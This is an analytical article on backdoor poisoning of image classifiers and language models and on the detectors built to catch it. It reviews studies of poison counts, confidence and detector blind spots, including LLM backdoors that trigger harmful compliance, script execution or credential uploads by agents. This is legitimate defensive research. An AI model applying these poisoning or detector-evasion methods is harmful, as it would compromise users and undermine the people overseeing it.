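1. Sort the training images that the model classifies as airplanes by confidence, and take the 50 highest and the 50 lowest.
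2. Learn one small patch that makes the model classify the 50 high-confidence images as anything except airplanes.
3. Put the same patch on the 50 low-confidence images and record the share that the model no longer classifies as airplanes. This share is the transfer ratio.
4. Repeat for every label, and flag the model if any label has an abnormally low transfer ratio.

The patch consists of a mask $M$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and a pattern $P$ of colours. The patched image is

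$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M \odot P$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The original pixel stays where the mask is 0, and the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1. For a label $z$, DTInspector searches for the mask and pattern that maximise

$$\sum_{x \in D_h} \left(1 - p_z(x')\right)^2 - \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1$$

where $D_h$ is the set of 50 high-confidence images, $p_z$ is the model's probability for label $z$, and $\lVert M \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. (Wang and colleagues describe the first part in words, as the squared error on the output for $z$.) The first part grows as the probability of "airplane" falls towards zero, and the second keeps the patch small. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.0001 and changes during the search so that the patch keeps flipping a large share of the high-confidence images, for example 95%.

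On a clean label, the patch has to override the content of 50 different images, and a patch that can do this will usually flip the low-confidence images too. On the target label, the 50 most confident images may all be frogs, trucks and ships that carry the trigger. The easiest way to flip them is to cover part of the trigger, so that the model classifies a frog as a frog again. Covering the same corner of a real airplane changes little, so the transfer ratio stays low.

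To decide what counts as abnormally low, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD, and a threshold of 3.5. They don't print the formula, but the usual one is

$$\text{index}_z = \frac{0.6745\,\left|r_z - \tilde r\right|}{\text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \text{median}_k \left|r_k - \tilde r\right|$$

where $r_z$ is the transfer ratio of label $z$ and $\tilde r$ is the median over all labels. The factor 0.6745 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data are normally distributed. Suppose nine labels have transfer ratios near 0.96, the tenth has 0.20, and the MAD is 0.01. The index of the tenth label is $0.6745 \times 0.76 / 0.01$, or about 51, and DTInspector flags the model.

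With a MAD that small, a label only 0.06 below the median, or three images out of 50, would also have an index above 3.5. Wang and colleagues therefore consider a model clean, whatever the index, if every label has a transfer ratio above 90%. In their example, one label is at 95% and the rest are at 100%, so the MAD is zero and the index has no finite value.

The size of an index above the threshold means little for a similar reason. With 50 images per label and ten labels, the smallest possible MAD above zero is 0.01, so the usual formula can't give an index above about 67. Wang and colleagues report 199.65 for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with these settings, so their program must differ from the usual formula, perhaps by including a small constant to prevent division by zero.

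### What it detected

In the AAAI version, DTInspector identified the backdoored model and the target label in 20 of 21 combinations of attack and dataset. It missed Refool, the reflection attack, on PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces. Wang and colleagues explain that the reflection covers the middle of the face, which the model also uses to recognise anybody. A patch there changes the model's predictions for clean faces as well, so the transfer ratio isn't low.

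Some of the successes were narrow. In the 2022 preprint by Wang and colleagues, the four attacks on traffic signs had indices of 3.66, 3.7, 4.5 and 4.9, against a threshold of 3.5. The 4.9 was for the Refool attack, but another table in the preprint lists 6.34 for Refool on traffic signs. If repeating a test can move the index by 1.4, the two lowest results could easily fall below the threshold.

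There is less evidence on false alarms. The two papers give indices for only four clean models, one per dataset. The indices range from 0.98 to 2.47, all correctly below 3.5. Even if DTInspector wrongly flagged half of all clean models, it would pass four in a row about one time in sixteen.

Wang and colleagues also compared DTInspector with four other detectors. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign a given label to clean images of any class, and treats an unusually small patch as a sign of a backdoor. ABS stimulates individual neurons and checks whether one can force a particular label. ULP and MNTD each train a second classifier on many clean and backdoored models to tell them apart. All the attacks below are variants of BadNets on CIFAR-10, and a dash means they report no result for that combination.

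| Attack | Neural Cleanse | ABS | ULP | MNTD | DTInspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison from one source class | Detected | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Three triggers, one target label | Detected | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Three triggers, three target labels | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 8-by-8 multicoloured square | – | – | Missed | Missed | Detected |
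| 12-by-12 red square | – | – | Missed | Missed | Detected |

In a separate test of trigger size, Neural Cleanse detected square triggers up to 10 pixels wide but missed those 13 pixels or wider. DTInspector detected a 22-by-22-pixel trigger, which covers almost half the image.

These are good results for DTInspector, but it has an advantage over Neural Cleanse unrelated to confidence. It works with the poisoned images, while Neural Cleanse has to reconstruct a trigger from clean images. A defender who has only the model can't use DTInspector.

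### How much of this is due to confidence?

Wang and colleagues tested a simpler method that uses the same 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence images but no patch. It averages the activations in the network's second-to-last layer over each group and measures the distance between the two averages. The method wrongly flagged two of four clean models. The results table shows seven false alarms among nine clean scores, but six of them are the same CIFAR-10 score of 6.95, repeated for six attacks. On CIFAR-10, the clean model scored higher than the model with the FTrojan backdoor, at 6.95 against 5.54.

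This isn't surprising, since the most and least typical airplanes in a clean dataset also differ. The test compares activations, not the confidence values themselves, so it can't show that those values are useless. But it does show that selecting the most and least confident samples is not enough to reveal a backdoor, and that the patch accounts for much of the difference in activations.

The ranking still matters if the explanation of the method is right. In the running example, 50 images drawn at random from those labelled "airplane" would include only two or three poisoned ones. For a patch to flip 95% of the 50 high-confidence images just by covering the trigger, at least 48 of them must be poisoned.

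That requirement is hard to meet. In Li and colleagues' BadNets test, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned. If the clean images among those 500 were spread evenly over the ten classes, about 78% of the ones labelled "airplane" would be poisoned. Covering the trigger would then change the prediction for 39 out of 50 images, and the patch would have to change it for nine real airplanes as well. Such a patch would probably also change the prediction for many low-confidence airplanes, which would hide the anomaly.

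In the appendix of the 2022 preprint, Wang and colleagues write that they tried other ways of obtaining the high- and low-confidence samples, "e.g., random sampling", and that the results showed little difference, but they give no numbers. The test used BadNets on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, so about a third of the images labelled "airplane" were poisoned.

One reading is that both groups were drawn at random from all the images with a given label, regardless of confidence. DTInspector's success would then have little to do with confidence, at least at that poisoning rate. But it is hard to see how the method could work then. Both groups would contain about the same mixture of frogs with patches and real airplanes, so a learned patch that flips 95% of one group should flip nearly as many of the other. The transfer ratio could be low only if the learned patch overfitted the 50 images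 used to learn it, and did so more for the target label than for the others.

The other reading is that they drew one group at random from a broad high-confidence region and the other from a broad low-confidence region. The remark would then mean only that the samples need not be the exact top and bottom 50. I think this reading is more likely because it fits better with the wording, which still refers to high- and low-confidence samples, and with another result in the same appendix, where DTInspector worked with anything from 50 to 2,000 images per group. A table of results with and without the ranking would show which reading is right.

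Two other results don't fit the explanation well under either reading. DTInspector flagged one model trained with only 35 poisoned images, so at least 15 of its 50 high-confidence images were clean. It also detected two clean-label attacks, SIG on all four datasets and Refool on three. Wang and colleagues write that the patch makes the model predict poisoned images' original labels, but under a clean-label attack the original label is the target label. A photo of an airplane still shows an airplane after the patch covers the trigger. Perhaps the model relied on the trigger so heavily that it made little use of the rest of those images, but neither paper tests this.

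Wang and colleagues also use the learned patch to remove a backdoor without any ranking. They put it on every training image with the suspicious label, delete the images whose prediction changes, and retrain. For BadNets, this lowered ASR from 96.34% to 7.66% and benign accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With three target labels, it deleted so many images that accuracy fell from 84% to 70%. The method does not use the model's confidence in its predictions before the patch is added.

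### Does the prediction survive a disturbance?

Several other detectors rely entirely on such responses. STRIP blends an input with several clean images and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. Blending a frog with a truck usually makes a classifier's prediction less certain, but if the frog image carries a trigger that survives the blending, the model still predicts the attacker's target class, "airplane".

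The toy model with two labels shows how this kind of stability differs from confidence. Suppose the trigger adds 6 to the score for "airplane" and the content of a frog image subtracts 4. The margin is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. A clean airplane with a margin of 4 has a confidence of 0.98. Now suppose blending halves the evidence from each image's content and leaves the trigger intact. The frog's margin rises to 4 and its confidence to 0.98, while the airplane's margin falls to 2 and its confidence to 0.88. The poisoned image's prediction is more stable even though its confidence was lower before blending. Detectors of this type depend on how much the trigger contributes to the score, so they could find a backdoor whose poisoned samples have only moderate confidence.

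Wang and colleagues applied STRIP to training data. On clean CIFAR-10, it flagged 163 images, all wrongly. After they added 250 poisoned images, it flagged 225, of which 65 were clean. They count this as a failure, and STRIP is a poor way to tell whether a dataset contains any poison, because it flagged similar numbers of images with and without it. As a filter, though, STRIP caught 160 of the 250 poisoned images and wrongly flagged only 0.13% of the clean ones.

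Liu, Khreishah and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Black-Box Defense Against Trojan Attacks (TrojDef)*, repeatedly add random noise to an input and track how the model's confidence changes. They derive a bound on confidence that separates triggered inputs from clean ones, assuming the attacker has planted the backdoor perfectly. The derivation in the 2022 preprint also requires the defender to know something about the training data. For imperfect backdoors, they adjust the bound with a nonlinear transformation to improve detection. The exact bound is derived for the case where high confidence is least in doubt, so it doesn't establish how confident a model with an imperfect but still reliable backdoor has to be.

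A defender may not need probabilities at all. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply all the pixel values of an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting off anything above the maximum brightness, and look only at the predicted labels. The score is

$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{\text{number of scaled copies with the same label as } x}{\text{number of scaled copies}}$$

If four of the five copies keep the original label, the score is 0.8, and a higher score makes the image more suspicious. There is also a proof that the scaled images keep the target label, but it applies to a simplified kernel model in the limit where the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones, which is very far from a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

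Guo and colleagues compared the two detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.989 against BadNets and SCALE-UP scored 0.971. STRIP did no better than chance against two other attacks, even though it had access to the model's probabilities. Against WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, STRIP scored 0.475 and SCALE-UP scored 0.918. Against ISSBA, which hides a different pattern in each image, STRIP scored 0.498 and SCALE-UP scored 0.945. All three attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time, so a backdoor can be highly reliable without making predictions stable under every kind of disturbance.

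A more recent method comes with what its developers describe as a certificate. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, train a preliminary model on the suspect data and measure how much random noise $\epsilon$ changes its probabilities for each image:

$$\Delta P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\max_k \left|p_k(x) - p_k(x+\epsilon)\right|\right]$$

The defender averages the change over three draws of noise and treats images with an unusually small average change as poisoned. The threshold is the sixth-lowest average change among 100 images known to be clean. If the clean training images behave like those 100, about 6% of them should fall at or below the threshold.

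The measured false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was between 5.9% and 29.6%, depending on how unequal the class sizes were. Chance can't explain the higher rates, since the random choice of 100 calibration images produces a standard deviation of only about 2.3 percentage points. This may be because the model was trained on the images being inspected but not on the calibration images. If its predictions are more stable on images it was trained on, too many clean training images will look poisoned.

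The certificate has a more basic problem. Lin and colleagues state that RPP is guaranteed to detect a poisoned image if the trigger's length $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is at least

$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p$ is the probability of the target label on the triggered image, and $\bar p_t$ is an upper limit on how often the model gives the target label to noisy copies without the trigger. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $\zeta$ is an upper limit on $\Delta P$, set to the detection threshold. The proof gives a lower limit on $\Delta P$ that shrinks as the trigger gets longer. So if $\Delta P$ is below the threshold, the trigger must have at least the stated length. The proof doesn't show the converse, that a long trigger keeps $\Delta P$ low, which is needed to guarantee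 detection.

The experiments do not depend on this, however. The table gives some of Lin and colleagues' results on a version of CIFAR-10 in which nine of the ten classes had half as many images as the largest. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images found, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.2% / 18.9% | 95.8% / 44.0% | 96.7% / 3.2% |
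| SIG | 88.6% / 30.7% | 99.0% / 40.1% | 93.0% / 4.7% |
| ISSBA | 40.2% / 22.8% | 90.6% / 29.8% | 89.0% / 10.9% |
| WaNet | 10.5% / 33.2% | 85.4% / 21.1% | 90.6% / 8.8% |

The results confirm that STRIP is weak against WaNet. They also show that SCALE-UP raises many more false alarms than one might expect from its high AUROC on BadNets. RPP's detection rate for ISSBA fell to 52.2% when the largest class was 100 times the size of the others.

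The best entry in the table has a detection rate of 96.7% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. In the running example, a defender with those rates would flag 242 of the 250 poisoned images and about 1,590 clean ones, so only 13% of the flagged images would be poisoned. Discarding all of them might be acceptable in a training set of 50,000, but the flags alone wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the data.

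### Long runs of near-certain tokens

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so a defender can examine a whole sequence of probabilities. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one behind DTInspector, monitors these probabilities during generation and stops the output as suspicious when more than 10 consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. Eleven such tokens have a joint probability of at least $0.99^{11}$, or about 90%, so the rule looks for text that the model would reproduce almost every time.

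ConfGuard relies on the target sentence being repeated during training. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same target sentence and training lasts three epochs, the model trains on that sentence 3,000 times, but on each clean example only three times. It almost memorizes the sentence, while ordinary text has several plausible continuations at many points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using a fixed command that downloads and runs a program as the target. They report that it detected nearly 100% of successful attacks in most settings, with few false alarms.

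These results are some of the clearest evidence that backdoored models can be extremely confident on triggered inputs. The models used greedy decoding, so the attack didn't need probabilities above 0.99 to succeed, and values that high must have come from training that continued after the attack already worked. But the poisoning rate was 10%. At 0.1%, the model would be trained on the target sentence only 30 times, and repetition would be a much weaker reason to expect high confidence.

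ConfGuard's rule also depends on the attacker wanting a fixed text of more than ten tokens. The single-word attack in *PoisonForge* gives the model no long string to memorise. A clean model might also produce a long run of near-certain tokens when it recites a well-known software licence. Such a run is evidence that the model has memorised a passage, but the defender still has to find out whether a trigger caused it.

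## How does the amount of poison change confidence and success?

Adding poisoned samples raises both the model's confidence on them and the attack success rate (ASR). The first few samples have almost no effect, the next few cause most of the increase, and thousands more add little. The toy model reproduces this pattern once it includes a penalty on large weights.

### A threshold, then diminishing returns

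As before, the trigger adds $w$ to the score for "airplane", and the content of an average frog image counts against that label by 4. Suppose there are $m$ poisoned frogs, all of them average, and training adds a penalty of $w^2/2$ to their total loss. It then minimises

$$\frac{w^2}{2} + m \ln\left(1 + e^{-(w-4)}\right)$$

At the minimum,

$$w = m\,(1 - p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w-4)}}$$

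where $p$ is the confidence on the poisoned samples. The penalty pulls $w$ towards zero with a strength of $w$, and each poisoned sample pushes it up with a strength of $1-p$, so $w$ settles where the two balance. The last column of the table assumes, as earlier, that the contrary evidence in new images varies around 4 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Poisoned samples, $m$ | Score added by the trigger, $w$ | Confidence on poisoned samples | ASR |
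|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.32 | 0.34 | 25% |
| 10 | 4.29 | 0.57 | 61% |
| 20 | 5.08 | 0.75 | 86% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.93 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 8.73 | 0.99 | nearly 100% |

A single poisoned sample pushes at almost full strength, but it raises $w$ only to about 1, and canceling the content of an average frog takes 4. $w$ reaches 4 when $m = 8$. Most frogs have contrary evidence close to 4, so many predictions flip at about the same point, and ASR rises from 25% to 86% between 5 and 20 samples.

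Beyond that, each poisoned sample has less effect on training as the model becomes more confident in its predictions on those samples. The shortfall in confidence, $1-p$, equals $w/m$. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 reduces it from 0.066 to 0.009, and the trigger's contribution, $w$, grows by only 2.1.

These counts apply only to this model. Doubling the penalty doubles the number of samples needed for any given $w$, and a trigger that is harder to learn would also need more.

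Using less poison is therefore a poor way for an attacker to combine low confidence with a high ASR. Cutting the number of poisoned samples from 100 to 20 lowers confidence from 0.93 to 0.75, but it also lowers ASR by 14 points.

### From 25 poisoned images to 25,000

In the DTInspector preprint, Wang and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who varies the poisoning rate to keep confidence down. They used BadNets on CIFAR-10 at twelve rates. The poison counts below are each rate multiplied by the 50,000 training images. DTInspector flags a model whose anomaly index is above 3.5.

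| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Benign accuracy | ASR | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25,000 | 80.33% | 98.23% | 51.94 |
| 40% | 20,000 | 81.24% | 97.80% | 84.64 |
| 30% | 15,000 | 83.44% | 97.33% | 30.35 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 83.94% | 97.35% | 18.20 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 84.95% | 96.85% | 33.05 |
| 3% | 1,500 | 85.05% | 96.34% | 199.65 |
| 0.10% | 50 | 85.39% | 77.71% | 32.04 |
| 0.09% | 45 | 85.13% | 75.53% | 6.67 |
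| 0.08% | 40 | 85.46% | 73.64% | 6.24 |
| 0.07% | 35 | 85.62% | 72.25% | 4.17 |
| 0.06% | 30 | 85.65% | 66.37% | 0.00 (missed) |
| 0.05% | 25 | 85.65% | 57.35% | 0.00 (missed) |

Adding more poisoned images has diminishing returns. Going from 25 images to 50 adds 20 points of ASR, while going from 1,500 to 25,000 adds less than two and lowers benign accuracy by almost five points. The results don't cover the start of the curve, where ASR is low, since even 25 images gave an ASR of 57%.

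The attacker is supposed to be lowering confidence, but the table contains no confidence values to show how far it fell. This seriously limits the table as a test of the claim about confidence. Wang and colleagues give one pair of confidence figures elsewhere, but it is for an ASR of 85%, which lies between the table's results for 50 and 1,500 images, and the table has no rows between those two.

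The anomaly index can't stand in for confidence either. It peaks at a rate of 3%, drops to 18.20 at 20% and rises again to 84.64 at 40%, while ASR hardly moves. (The peak also has an uncertain label. The same index of 199.65 appears in two other tables of the preprint, where the text gives the poisoning rate as 5%.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that DTInspector works as long as the attack is effective, with an ASR of 70% as the threshold. That threshold falls between the ASR of the last model DTInspector detected, 72.25%, and that of the first it missed, 66.37%, and they give no independent reason for choosing it. An attacker may well be satisfied with 66%. If the outcomes on different images are independent, an attacker with that rate would succeed at least once in three attempts about 96% of the time.

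If the claim is right, detection may have stopped at 0.06% because the model was no longer confident enough on the poisoned samples for them to stand out. A simpler explanation is possible, though it is an inference that is not tested in the preprint. At 0.06% there are only 30 poisoned images, so at least 20 of the 50 high-confidence images that DTInspector examines must be clean. Covering the trigger could then flip at most 60% of the group, and a patch that also worked on real airplanes would hide the anomaly.

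This explanation isn't complete, because the detector caught the model with 35 poisoned images, where the limit would have been 70%. Rerunning the missed cases with samples of 20 images would help separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues tried only larger samples, and on a heavily poisoned model. They justified the default sample size of 50 by saying that an effective attack usually needs hundreds or thousands of poisoned images, although their own table lists an ASR of 77.71% with 50 poisoned images.

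These counts may not hold in other experiments. *Research on Impact of Backdoor Poisoning Ratio on Deep Learning Model* (2025) reports that ASR on CIFAR-10 rose only to about 81%, and that a good attack needs a poisoning ratio of 0.2 to 0.3. If that ratio is a share of the whole training set, it means 10,000 to 15,000 images, at least 200 times as many as Wang and colleagues needed to reach 78%.

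### Does clean data dilute the poison?

In Wang and colleagues' table, the training set size is fixed, so the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned samples rise together, and either could explain the result. The same is true of *BackdoorVLM* (2025). It found that image triggers which did poorly against a vision-language model at a 1% poisoning rate all reached a high ASR at about 5%. Separating the effects of rate and count requires varying the amount of clean data as well.

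In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the smaller ones got half or twice that. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

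To measure success, they had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so it is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while attacks with 100 documents failed throughout training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The bounds that divide by the poisoning rate are too loose to guarantee anything at such low rates.

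Souly and colleagues didn't measure confidence on the poisoned documents, but we wouldn't expect it to be high for this attack, because random tokens can't be predicted. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly, without memorising individual documents, would spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of some 200,000 tokens. Its confidence in each token of the gibberish would be close to zero and its loss about 12, even though the backdoor would work very well. This doesn't contradict the claim by Wang and colleagues, which is about classifiers with a single target label. But extending that claim to language models would require restricting it to attacks with a predictable output.

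A second set of experiments came closer to such a target, using text that switches from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many were packed into the same batch. They suggest this is because learning takes a certain number of successive updates, and samples in one batch share a single update.

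Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5-turbo passed an ASR of 80% on the German task with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. For another backdoor, which made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, they fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the poison count. According to this formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned samples among 1,000 examples and about 34 among 100,000. The exact counts deserve some caution. The corresponding formula for GPT-3.5-turbo gives 32 to 37, well below the 50 to 90 that the runs needed, and Souly and colleagues note that many different formulas could fit the same data.

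*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a similar threshold with a much simpler target. Its poisoned examples teach a model to answer "Sure" when the trigger appears. The share of triggered prompts that got this answer rose sharply to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. The pattern was similar for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models with one and eight billion parameters.

The toy model suggests why clean data might matter so little, and when it might matter more. (This is an inference from the model, not a finding of these papers.) Clean images don't carry the patch, so they don't appear in the equation for $w$, and only the count $m$ does. But that version sets the penalty against the total loss. If training minimises the average loss over $n$ samples instead, with a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$, the balance becomes

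$$w = \frac{m}{\lambda n}\,(1-p)$$

and $w$ depends on the poisoning rate $m/n$. Ordinary weight decay works like this if training continues long enough for push and penalty to balance. An image classifier that sees its data 200 times may get there. In a single pass, which is what Souly and colleagues used for fine-tuning Llama, the weights may never reach that balance, and the number of pushes they have received matters more.

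Training on clean data afterwards can still undo a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the 100,000 clean examples that followed reduced ASR to nearly zero. They also found that the number of poisoned samples needed depended more on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, than on the size of the dataset. With GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% ASR from 20 to 90.

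### The count depends on the behaviour

The near-constant number of poisoned documents needed for one backdoor may not be enough for another. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving two members of Souly's team, tested a more complex behaviour. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text, a small part of which described a rule linking a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. With 250 poisoned documents, ASR was 0% in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes.

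Part of the difference may come from the later training, since Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining. But results were uneven even with many more poisoned documents. With 50,000 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, ASR was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of the variation. At a fixed poisoning rate of 0.1%, ASR ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% across three runs of the middle model.

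Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the command, which gives higher figures than a per-answer rate. In one run of the largest model, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 20% of prompts succeeded but only 4% of individual answers contained the command. If every prompt had the same 4% chance per answer, about 73% of prompts would have succeeded. The model must therefore have been much more likely to give the command on some triggered prompts than on others, which an average over prompts would not show.

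The form of the poison mattered as much as its amount. With a poisoning rate of 0.1% and an ordinary file path as the trigger, the largest model had an ASR of 92.7% when the documents stated the rule in plain prose and 3.2% when they demonstrated it in chat transcripts. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar spread in another setting. In two of its attack scenarios, 100 poisoned samples produced an ASR of at least 99%, while three others stayed below 8% at twice the poisoning rate.

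*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. The poisoned examples teach a four-billion-parameter agent to upload the user's credentials, in addition to doing its assigned task, whenever the system date is in 2026. The paper counts the backdoor as installed if ASR reaches 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even though 750 made up 49% of the data in some runs. Successful installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

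The share of poison did affect how often models uploaded credentials on requests without the trigger. Of the 36 models with an installed backdoor and no more poisoned than clean examples, 31 did so on at most 2% of these requests. Of the 27 trained on more poisoned than clean examples, only 7 stayed within that limit. Clean examples may not weaken a backdoor much, but they teach the model not to upload credentials when the trigger is absent.

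Pallakonda and colleagues also report one of the few comparisons between training loss and success. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had final training losses within 0.007 of each other, but their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The four models could still have differed greatly in their confidence on the tokens that determine whether the attack works, because training loss is an average over many tokens and the backdoor may depend on very few of them. Suppose half the examples are poisoned, each has 300 tokens that count towards the loss, and one token decides whether the upload begins. Raising that token's probability from 0.40 to 0.99 could turn failure into success under greedy decoding, which the researchers used for this test, but would lower the average loss by only 0.0015.

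## Can an attack stay reliable when confidence is lower?

Using less poison lowers both confidence and the attack success rate (ASR), so an attacker who wants a reliable trigger at low confidence needs another method. Two papers suggest that this is possible. *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) reports ASRs above 90% with a target-label probability that was usually well below 1. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks whose poisoned samples are harder to separate from clean ones, with ASRs of 76.5% and 97.5% on CIFAR-10.

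For classifiers that return their top class, both findings are evidence against the claim that a reliable attack strictly requires confident predictions on poisoned samples, although neither tests it directly. Peng and colleagues measured probabilities on triggered inputs, not on poisoned samples, and their lowest values (about 0.5) don't come from the same tests as the ASRs above 90%. Qi and colleagues measured how far apart poisoned and clean samples are in the network's internal representations, not confidence.

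### The cost of a small margin

The best defence of the claim is that a low-confidence backdoor is fragile. In a model with two labels, a probability of 0.55 for the target label means a margin of 0.20, and a probability of 0.95 means a margin of 2.94. If something later changes the margin by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it reverses the first prediction about 42% of the time and the second about 0.2% of the time. The ASR of a backdoor with a probability of 0.55 on every triggered input would therefore drop from 100% to about 58%.

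If "reliable" includes surviving such changes, an attack needs some confidence. A prediction needs a margin of 1.64, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.84, to survive 95% of them, and a confidence of 0.91 to survive 99%.

However, these figures assume the disturbance has a fixed size. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that scaling down a linear model's weights lowers its confidence without changing its accuracy. Dividing all the scores by 14.7 reduces the margin from 2.94 to 0.20 and the confidence to 0.55. But it also divides the effect of image noise on the scores by 14.7, so the noise still reverses only 0.2% of predictions. Confidence is therefore only a rough guide to resistance to input noise, which depends on the margin relative to the noise's effect on the scores.

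Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) can disturb a backdoor differently because it may weaken the trigger on all images at once. Suppose every triggered input has a margin of 0.20 and fine-tuning lowers the trigger's contribution by 0.5. Every prediction then flips, and the ASR falls from 100% to zero. In the earlier toy model with a trigger contribution of 6, the margins average 2 and vary from image to image, so the same reduction only lowers the ASR from 98% to 93%.

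### Do working triggers survive noise?

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, measured how stable predictions are around triggered inputs. They added random noise to each input 250 times, recorded the predicted class each time, and computed the entropy

$$W_\sigma(x) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to class $k$, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. If every copy gets the same class, $W_\sigma$ is zero. In the two-label example, the prediction that flips 42% of the time has an entropy of 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69, and the one that flips 0.2% of the time has an entropy of about 0.01.

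Predictions were much more stable on triggered inputs than on clean ones, and attacks tended to succeed more often when stability was higher. The correlation between average entropy and ASR was −0.77 across 17 cases on CIFAR-10 and −0.58 across 79 combinations of network and target class on Fashion-MNIST. Grosse and colleagues excluded networks in which the trigger worked less often than chance, so these figures cover only triggers that the networks had at least partly learned.

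This is expected if successful triggers usually have large margins. Guo and colleagues also found that, as they multiplied the pixel values, average confidence stayed fairly stable on poisoned samples while it fell on clean ones. But both groups tested attacks that were not designed to keep confidence low. Grosse and colleagues explicitly left open whether an adaptive attack could succeed without stable predictions.

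Predictions can also be stable without poisoning. Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to compute patterns that push any image towards a chosen class, and these patterns produced stable predictions even in networks trained only on clean data.

### Do weak backdoors fail sooner under fine-tuning?

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, a different group from the one behind *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, approached this question with both theory and experiments. Their theorem covers strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single minimum. It says that fine-tuning on clean data brings the model within a distance $\epsilon$ of the clean optimum after

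$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\left(\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b\right)}$$

steps. Here $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate, $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ are lower limits on the curvature of the loss on poisoned and clean data, and $\gamma_p$ is an upper limit on the curvature for poisoned data. If $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ are equal, ten times the poisoning rate means ten times as many steps. More poison should therefore make a backdoor last longer.

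Neural networks don't have such simple losses, and the experiments only partly agreed. The researchers planted backdoors in image classifiers, then repeatedly updated the models with clean, gradually changing data and counted the updates for which ASR stayed above 50%. As the poisoning rate rose from zero, backdoors survived more updates. Past a certain rate they survived fewer, and eventually none, for all three attacks and both datasets. More visible triggers lasted longer. This would fit the margin argument if those triggers also produce larger margins, but the researchers didn't measure margins or confidence.

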